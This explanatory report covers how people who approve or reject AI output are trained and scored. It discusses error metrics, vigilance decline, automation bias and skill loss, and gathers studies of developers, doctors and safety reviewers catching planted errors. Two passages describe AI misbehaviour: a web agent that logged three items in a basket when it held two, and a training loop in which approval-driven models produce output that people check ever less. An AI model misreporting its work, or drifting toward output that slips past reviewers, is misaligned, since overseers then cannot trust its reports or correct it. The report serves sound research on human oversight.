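# Training and monitoring the people who check AI output

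## What verifiers of AI output do and how their errors are counted

A verifier of AI output is a person who approves, rejects or corrects individual outputs of an AI system. Verifiers work in software, medicine, public administration and many other fields. Employers may use them as a safeguard by choice or because the law requires one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses. An organisation that relies on verifiers has to train them, find out how many errors they miss, notice when someone has got worse, and decide when to take that person off the job, all of which require a sound way of counting errors.

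Verifying AI output is one part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides into layers. Verifiers work in the real-time layer, where people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. Other people monitor the system's performance in aggregate, and others enforce regulations and contracts. According to the paper, how well someone detects errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether that person can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

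### Three verifiers at work

A coding agent is a program that plans and carries out software tasks by itself. Under manual approval, it shows the developer each command or file change and waits for a yes or no before going ahead. Most requests are routine, such as listing a folder or running the tests, but an occasional one could delete a database. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions in new sessions on the company's individual and team plans. The manual prompts return if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

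Approving commands is a small part of supervising an agent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. These developers also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the finished code.

The second verifier is a doctor. A patient writes through a clinic's web portal about a sore elbow, and a language model drafts a reply, which the doctor can send, edit or discard and write afresh. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* prints one such draft alongside the reply the physician sent. The 103-word draft raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy and told the patient that no test results were available. The physician's reply was 59 words. The draft also ended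 with a line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited the message. Because that line is already in the draft, its presence in a sent message is not evidence that anyone reviewed or edited it.

According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically process about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day. That leaves 36 seconds per message, and the faults in an AI-drafted reply can be subtle. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, in which AI drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions and relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The skipped questions are harder to spot. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that finding an omission means recognising something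 that is absent from the page.

The third verifier works at an AI company and reads users' conversations that an automated detector has flagged as possibly dangerous. In the process described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, then decide whether the exchange breaks the rules, needs closer review by others, or needs no further review. Often people read only a small fraction of the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search of those exchanges for harmful biological content, in which a model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 that did not, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts.

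The doctor trained for a decade and the developer for perhaps half that, but as verifiers they both do a small task. They give each item one of two or three possible verdicts, then move on to the next. The work is narrow because somebody or something else chose the item and wrote the text. It is repetitive because the same kind of item returns all day and usually deserves the same verdict, which leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

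### The terms

Scoring a verifier requires an answer key, which is a set of agreed correct verdicts to compare with the verifier's decisions. A miss is a wrong AI output that the verifier approves. The catch rate (called sensitivity in medicine) is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier stops. A false alarm is a correct output that the verifier rejects or needlessly changes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that become false alarms. The base rate is the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them.

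All of these refer to the AI's output, which for a safety reviewer is the flag. If the detector flags a harmless conversation and the reviewer upholds the flag, that counts as a miss, and an innocent user may lose an account. If the reviewer dismisses a correct flag, that counts as a false alarm, although in ordinary speech people would say the reviewer had missed a dangerous user. Anyone comparing figures from different workplaces has to check how each one defines a miss and a false alarm.

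Base rates also differ widely between jobs. Most commands from a coding agent are probably harmless. In the Anthropic search, staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, only a handful of conversations that might have had both benign and harmful uses. If the flags were meant to identify real misuse, nearly all of them were wrong.

Drift is a lasting change in a verifier's catch rate, false-alarm rate or standard, rather than chance variation. The standard is how bad an output has to be before the verifier rejects it, and it can change without any loss of skill. Engineers also use the term "model drift" for a change in an AI system's own performance over time. The two are easy to confuse, because a verifier who suddenly rejects twice as much may have become stricter or may be looking at worse output.

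Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without an examination that could have revealed an error. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, makes a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It reserves "meaningful" for involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and contrasts this with a formality or "symbolic gesture". Automation bias, a related idea, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of searching for evidence oneself. According to the EDPS, a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has made a decision equivalent to an automated one.

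Whether a check counts as rubber-stamping depends on which faults it could have revealed. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. This is a real examination for the faults that the tests cover, but a rubber stamp for all others, however conscientious the developer feels. Users can also switch the check off. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets any shell command run without asking. Those users have stopped verifying, which is visible in their settings, whereas rubber-stamping leaves a record of checks that never took place.

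### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. One verifier approves everything. A second examines each output and rejects 60 of the 100 wrong ones, but also rejects 198 (2%) of the 9,900 good ones. For comparison, the table adds a verifier who rejects everything and one who rejects 258 outputs at random, the same number the second verifier rejects.

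| Verifier | Wrong outputs stopped (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 9,900) | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Examines each item | 60 | 198 | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Rejects 258 at random | about 3 | about 255 | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% | 0% |

Overall accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. By that measure, the best verifier in the table is the rubber-stamper, who checks nothing and makes 100 mistakes, while the person who examines the items makes 238 (40 misses and 198 false alarms). But only the person who examines the items improves the released output without blocking all of it. Of the 9,742 items this person approves, 40 are wrong, or about 0.4%, compared with 1% of those the rubber-stamper approves.

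Accuracy is misleading here because it weights a miss and a false alarm equally. The careful verifier raises 3.3 false alarms for each error stopped. That is worthwhile if a false alarm means a minute of rework and a miss means losing a customer's data. If the outputs are spelling suggestions, the checking probably isn't worth paying for.

Accuracy also moves when the verifier does not. Let the AI get worse, so that 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, and keep both people's habits the same. Approving everything now scores 90%, and the careful verifier scores 94.2%. For a base rate *p*, the rubber-stamper's accuracy is 1 − *p* and the careful verifier's is 0.6*p* + 0.98(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 3.2%. Below that point a manager who ranks staff by accuracy will rank the rubber-stamper first. (A real person's catch rate may not hold steady as errors become rarer, which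 makes the comparison harder still.)

The rate of agreement with the AI also fails to distinguish good verifiers from bad ones. The verifier who stops 60 errors and the one who rejects at random both agree with the AI 97.4% of the time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This contrast is a stronger hint that they approve prompts without reading them, but people also reject plans for reasons of taste, and plans may be wrong more often than commands.

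The EDPS report similarly concludes more than its evidence shows. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendation. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers would also have followed the tool frequently if it was usually right.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI drafts offered to them. They did not necessarily find fault with the rest, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and staff could always start a reply from scratch.

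A verifier's record therefore needs both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, each with its own denominator, because a person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The careful verifier wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, but 77% of that person's rejections are mistaken, so a supervisor who looks only at rejected items will form a poor opinion of somebody doing useful work. The 40 bad outputs the verifier missed went out with the good ones, and in live work nobody knows how many such misses there are unless someone looks for them.

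### Why cytology, baggage screening and exam marking

Few studies follow verifiers of AI output in their ordinary work. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the literature on oversight as largely conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Three older trades have had to measure individual people's repetitive judgements for much longer.

Cytology staff in cervical screening look at slides of cells and decide which are normal. Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide which to search. Exam markers score the same question in hundreds of scripts. In all three jobs, one person gives one verdict on each case, many times a day, and a mistake can seriously harm someone the checker never meets. Cytology staff and airport screeners are also looking for something rare, as is the developer approving commands. Exam marking, which has no rare fault to find, is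 included because markers have to hold a common standard on answers about which reasonable people differ.

These trades also have ways to find misses. Laboratories have a second person re-read slides, sometimes without seeing the first verdict (a blind second review). Airports use planted items, which are cases with known answers mixed into live work and not labelled as tests. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. Exam boards similarly mix in scripts that senior examiners have already marked.

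The comparison is weakest where it relies on standardised cases. Laboratories prepare slides by a fixed method, and guns look much the same on an X-ray from year to year, but AI output changes with each model version. A collection of planted errors from last year's model may consist largely of mistakes the current model no longer makes and include none of its new ones. A verifier could score well on that collection while missing most of the current model's errors. Gaube and colleagues list changes in model performance over time, opacity and short development cycles among the reasons overseeing AI is harder than overseeing older automation.

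AI output may also have no single right answer. The Dartmouth researchers measured how closely AI drafts matched what physicians would write, in effect treating doctors' replies as the correct answers, but two good doctors will answer the same patient differently. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials edited nearly every draft before sending it. Some edits repaired errors and others were a matter of style, and nobody can count false alarms without a rule for telling the two apart.

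As a partial remedy, exam boards accept any mark within a set distance of the agreed one. The equivalent for a patient message would be a short list of faults that a verifier must stop, such as a wrong dose or a missing question about chest pain. Any other difference in wording would be allowed. The message could then be scored, but lesser faults would not count.

Another difference is that a baggage screener working without automated help forms a view of the bag from the image, while a verifier of AI output starts from a finished, usually fluent answer and has to find a reason to doubt it. Error rates from the older trades are therefore a poor guide to how many AI errors a person will catch. The methods those trades use to measure errors should carry over better. They should be easiest to apply to commands that are plainly destructive or plainly harmless, and harder to apply to flagged conversations,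 where experienced reviewers may disagree about the correct answer.

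## Why checking gets worse with repetition

A verifier who stops 60 of every 100 wrong outputs now may stop fewer later today or next year. Psychologists have studied four ways this can happen. Attention can fade during a long watch (the vigilance decrement). People also overlook rare things more often than common ones (the low-prevalence effect), rely too much on a machine's suggestions (automation bias), and lose skills they no longer use. All four cause misses, but over different lengths of time, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

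### Attention over a shift

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. According to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

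In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's test. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or once every hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

In Mackworth's experiments, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a break. They also improved sharply after a telephone message an hour into the task urged them to try harder. Telling people in advance when they should be especially alert made no difference, so the call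 may have helped because it interrupted the task. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, classes the call as an interruption.

Mackworth's finding probably applies better to a developer watching an agent's actions scroll past than to a doctor working through an inbox. The skipped step in Mackworth's test was gone in a second, while a drafted reply to a patient stays on the screen until the doctor decides. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over a watch when the signal stays in view. The National Academies also describe experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

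Researchers also disagree about what declines. A tired watcher may become worse at telling signals from everything else, may want stronger evidence before reporting one, or may simply stop looking for a while. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements, separates the first two possibilities by using the catch rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* together. It defines sensitivity as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A verifier who stops 60% of wrong outputs and rejects 2% of correct ones has a *d′* of about 2.3. Suppose that this person's catch rate then falls to 49%:

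| What changed | Catch rate | False alarms per 1,000 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 20 |
| Worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones (*d′* falls to 2.0) | 49% | 20 |
| More reluctant to reject anything (*d′* stays at 2.3) | 49% | 10 |
| Approves 18% of items without looking | 49% | 16 |

Only the false alarms differ between the last three rows, and chance alone can move counts this small by several either way.

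Psychologists have argued over such differences since 1963, when Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to growing reluctance to report, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity declined under most conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in modern vigilance experiments raise almost no false alarms from the start. If they become more reluctant to report, their false-alarm rate can barely fall, so only the catch rate drops and the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that this can happen but rejects the conclusion that sensitivity never declines. The same calculation could wrongly show a loss of sensitivity in verifiers who approve nearly everything.

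### When errors are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered artificial images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Some of these misses may have been hasty answers, since people in a later laboratory search caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn, and lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who show it.

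Searching for rare targets is closer to a verifier's situation than the clock test is, because searchers miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like. The best evidence from real work is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the women screened had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

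The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but people may look harder when they know somebody is scoring them. The false alarm rate was somewhat lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), which would fit a greater reluctance to report cancer there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

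A verifier may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in AI output because the AI has improved. Even so, fewer errors may get through in total. To illustrate with the radiologists' figures, if 5,000 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the verifier misses 12% of them, 600 errors get through. If 100 are wrong and the verifier misses 30%, 30 get through.

People may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of error when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-search game found 92% of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been unfamiliar or hard to see. Even so, a doctor who regularly corrects clumsy wording in AI drafts could be badly prepared to catch the wrong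 dose that appears in one draft in a thousand.

The reason rarity has this effect is less settled than it was. The usual explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a target and quicker to give up the search. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mind wandering could explain it. Sixty people searched for a coloured T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they were asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

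Researchers can't randomly assign people to daydream, so boredom or weak motivation might have caused both the wandering and the misses. A target in 10% of displays is also far more common than a cancer in a screening clinic. But if the finding holds, rare targets and long watches both cause some misses by making people's minds wander. Dewis and colleagues also found that people took longer to answer "absent" when their minds were wandering, so a verifier who spends a full minute on an item hasn't necessarily examined it.

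### Following the machine's suggestion

Unlike the failures in both of those cases, automation bias depends on a machine's suggestions. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and distinguished it from complacency. Complacency means watching an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads people to act on a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and traced both to where people direct their attention.

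Critics object to the labels "complacency" and "bias". Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and complacency* (2000), argued that researchers should work out how often an ideal operator would have checked before calling a real one complacent. Someone who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be dividing limited attention sensibly, and will still miss some failures. By this argument, an experimenter who wants to prove bias has to show that the system's suggestion made the person's judgement worse, not just that the person missed a failure.

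*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) comes close to such a test. Participants looked at images of ten letters and decided whether one was a perfect T, with its crossbar exactly in the centre. Without help, 37 people found about 74% of the Ts. In the next experiment, 208 people saw the same kind of image with a blue box around the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves, so that the "model" was right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the time, and warned participants that it could be wrong.

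Overall accuracy rose with the accuracy of the boxes. But when the model failed to mark a T, participants were less likely to find it than people who had worked without any boxes. They searched less thoroughly because a box usually marked the T for them.

False boxes, which were drawn around a letter that was not a T, should have been easy to reject because participants only had to look inside the box. Nearly everyone rejected them with the less accurate models, but participants accepted significantly more of them with the 95% model than with the 50% model. Matzen and colleagues conclude that people became complacent when the model made very few errors.

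The evidence for that last step is thin. In the 95% condition, each participant saw only two false boxes. A third experiment, with 587 people and models that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, found a similar downward trend that was not statistically significant. It did not include a 95% model, so the effect may appear only when errors are very rare. The design also cannot separate automation bias from the low-prevalence effect, because a more accurate model makes errors less often by definition. The finding about unmarked Ts is better supported because it has an unaided comparison group.

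### Skills that go unused

*Ironies of automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic source on skill loss. It is an argument rather than an experiment, and it concerns operators who supervise automated industrial processes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises Bainbridge as arguing that the more the system can do, the more the operator's skill and grasp of the situation decay, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. A skilled person who has only watched for years may be out of practice when the system fails, and a newcomer may never have acquired the skill.

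In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

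The fall of six percentage points in unaided work is consistent with skill loss, but this was an observational study. The patients before and after were different people, and doctors did not choose at random whom to examine with the AI. The centres also became busier. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors would also have found fewer adenomas. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, though they may have lost the habit of looking carefully sooner.

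### Whether checking wears down the checker

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument. They argue that supervising an AI agent damages the abilities that supervision needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). People who hand demanding work to an agent get less practice in gathering evidence and questioning conclusions. They lose track of what the agent is doing and start to judge its output by shortcuts, such as whether it reads fluently. They are then poorly prepared to notice or repair mistakes when something goes wrong.

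AI systems add a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate them on signs of user approval. When a tired person approves a plan because it is confidently written and easy to skim, the training process counts that approval as success. Later versions produce more plans like it, which people examine even less. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is not a reliable sign of good work.

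Their position paper contains no new data and presents the loop as a possibility. The research it cites shows that people over-rely on AI and take shortcuts. But much of that research concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay while researchers record their brain activity, rather than people whose job is to judge whether outputs are right. The paper also draws on interviews with 17 developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi. Some of the developers felt distant from the code they had to review, but the study did not measure anyone's ability over time. Neither source follows verifiers for months and compares the share of errors they catch at the start and the end.

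There is also evidence that repetition can help. The National Academies describe an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which several hundred practice trials made a detection task automatic, after which performance held steady through the session. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one participant reported that practice from day to day had raised correct detections and reduced false ones. These were simple tasks over short periods, so they are weak evidence about reviewing code for a year. Still, Mitchell and colleagues' argument is stronger for verifiers who just click "approve" than for those who work out whether each output is correct, because the latter are practising that judgement.

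The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference makes oversight harder, but it does not establish that the overseer's ability declines, because a job can be too difficult from the first day.

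### What each kind of decline looks like

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving people who miss them a break, different work or retraining. Which of these would help depends on why the person missed the error, which can be inferred from the pattern over many items but not from a single miss.

| Mechanism | Pattern in the records | What else could produce it |
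|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Catch rate falls within a shift and recovers after a break | Harder items arrive late in the day |
| Low-prevalence effect | Catch rate falls as errors become rarer, often with fewer false alarms | A better AI makes subtler errors |
| Automation bias | Verifier approves a wrong suggestion but judges the same kind of item correctly without one | The items with suggestions were harder |
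| Skill loss | Unaided work gets worse over months, and rest does not restore it | Heavier workload or different cases |

Confusing two of these can waste a good deal of money, because rest won't restore a lost skill and a course won't cure fatigue. A course can easily appear to cure fatigue, though, if a manager retrains a tired verifier and tests them first thing the next morning. The catch rate will have recovered after a night's rest, and the manager may credit the training, but the misses will return by the following afternoon.

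The choice of test can also hide the other problems. A verifier may do well on a test in which half the items are wrong and still miss the rare errors in live work, as the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues did with cancers. A test can measure automation bias only if it includes AI suggestions for the verifier to follow, but then it can't show how much skill the verifier has left, because correct answers may have come from the suggestions.

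Skill loss is the hardest of the four to detect because detecting it requires comparing people's recent unaided work with their earlier work. The Polish centres could do this because their doctors still examined nearly half of their patients without AI. Where a system drafts every reply or writes all the code, there may be no recent unaided work to compare.

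## Published error rates of people who check AI output

Most published error rates for people who check AI output come from experiments in which researchers planted errors. The planted errors have included plainly dangerous computer commands and heart murmurs that an AI labeled normal. Catch rates have ranged from about one error in seven to about three in four.

### Commands and code

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, but it could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The company's automated check, a classifier model, stopped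 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Having a person check the commands the classifier let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming people behaved the same way in that role. If the testers had been equally likely to stop every command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

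Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show how any one person's performance changed. Fatigue or a long run of harmless prompts could explain the difference, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

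Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default in place of manual approval, and it chose the test, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Someone who rejected one prompt in seven at random would have stopped about as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

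Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 in which developers were doing their own work. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but the developers had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

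A reviewer of finished code has more to read than a single command, and the code can pass its tests and still have faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two it passed the check but broke a written requirement, which the researchers call a silent defect. The researchers warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

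One silent defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One of the 72 tasks had no usable result.) The researchers traced what happened in the other 43 cases:

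| What the programmer did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the programmer never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Most of these programmers were busy, and few would have said they were rubber-stamping. The results also depend on the counting rule. If verifiers had only had to reject bad code, and not repair it, the four cases in the last row would have counted as successes.

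More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Neither experience with AI agents nor confidence predicted success. The programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

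The programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. A supervisor could therefore learn something when a verifier reports having been less careful than usual, but not from comparing different people's ratings. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so reviewing slowly did not necessarily help them find it.

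A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure renewed people's attention and that a single success weakened it again.

The second figure comes from only six people, though, and it is suspiciously low. Programmers who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed 39%. If extra alertness had worn off, the rate should have fallen to about that level, not to 9%. A correct result after a failure may reassure people more than usual, or the low figure may be due to chance. The researchers still found a gap after allowing for differences in task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive.

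Errors that a research team plants in code may also differ from those that agents make. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied mistakes that an agent made on its own. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that browsed the web for them. Across three set tasks, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In one, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping basket, when the basket held two. The participant read the log and believed it.

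In a third study, with 12 participants, the researchers tried a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, though a moderate gain could easily go undetected in a study this small. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. Users' confidence may therefore be a poor way to judge a review screen.

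### Doctors and AI advice

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a misspelt medicine name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

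On average, 20 doctors each missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts they checked, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five noticed the problem with a child's diagnosis. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so others changed the wording but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

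The study's main weakness is that its result rests on four errors. It also had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without AI. Some participants may have missed the outdated vaccine advice because their own knowledge was out of date, not because the draft misled them. Nearly all of them would presumably have recognised ketoacidosis in an examination question, but the study did not test what they would have written unaided.

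The simulation also differed from a working inbox. A little over a fifth of its drafts were faulty. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in cancer care in which about 7% of drafts risked severe harm or death. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the second counts only the most serious faults. Clinicians at work can also ignore a draft, while the doctors in the simulation had agreed to edit every one.

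Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether medical staff would notice an AI malfunctioning. The 48 participants were 18 final-year students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced physicians. They heard 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI suggested a classification for every recording. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% in the first block to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last.

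Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, but accepting every AI answer would have scored 90%, so their checking made the results worse. In the two middle blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its answer. In the last block, they were right only 58% of the time, but every AI answer was wrong, so they corrected more than half of them.

The first-block figure also gives a rough false-alarm rate. The AI was wrong once in ten recordings, so to end up at 81%, participants must have overturned between about 10% of its correct answers, if nobody caught the error, and about 21%, if everybody did.

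The final block is closer to a pure catch rate, because every correct answer meant overruling the AI. The result, 58%, is not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in that block, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from bad advice and how much from confusing recordings.

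After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked about changes. The second figure may be too high, because a direct question can lead people to report a change they hadn't noticed, and there was no comparison group whose AI stayed reliable. A verifier can therefore reject many individual errors without noticing that the AI has got worse.

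### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One popular remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help people resist bad advice, and randomly assigned half their participants to do it. It made no difference overall, but in the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's opinion at the start.

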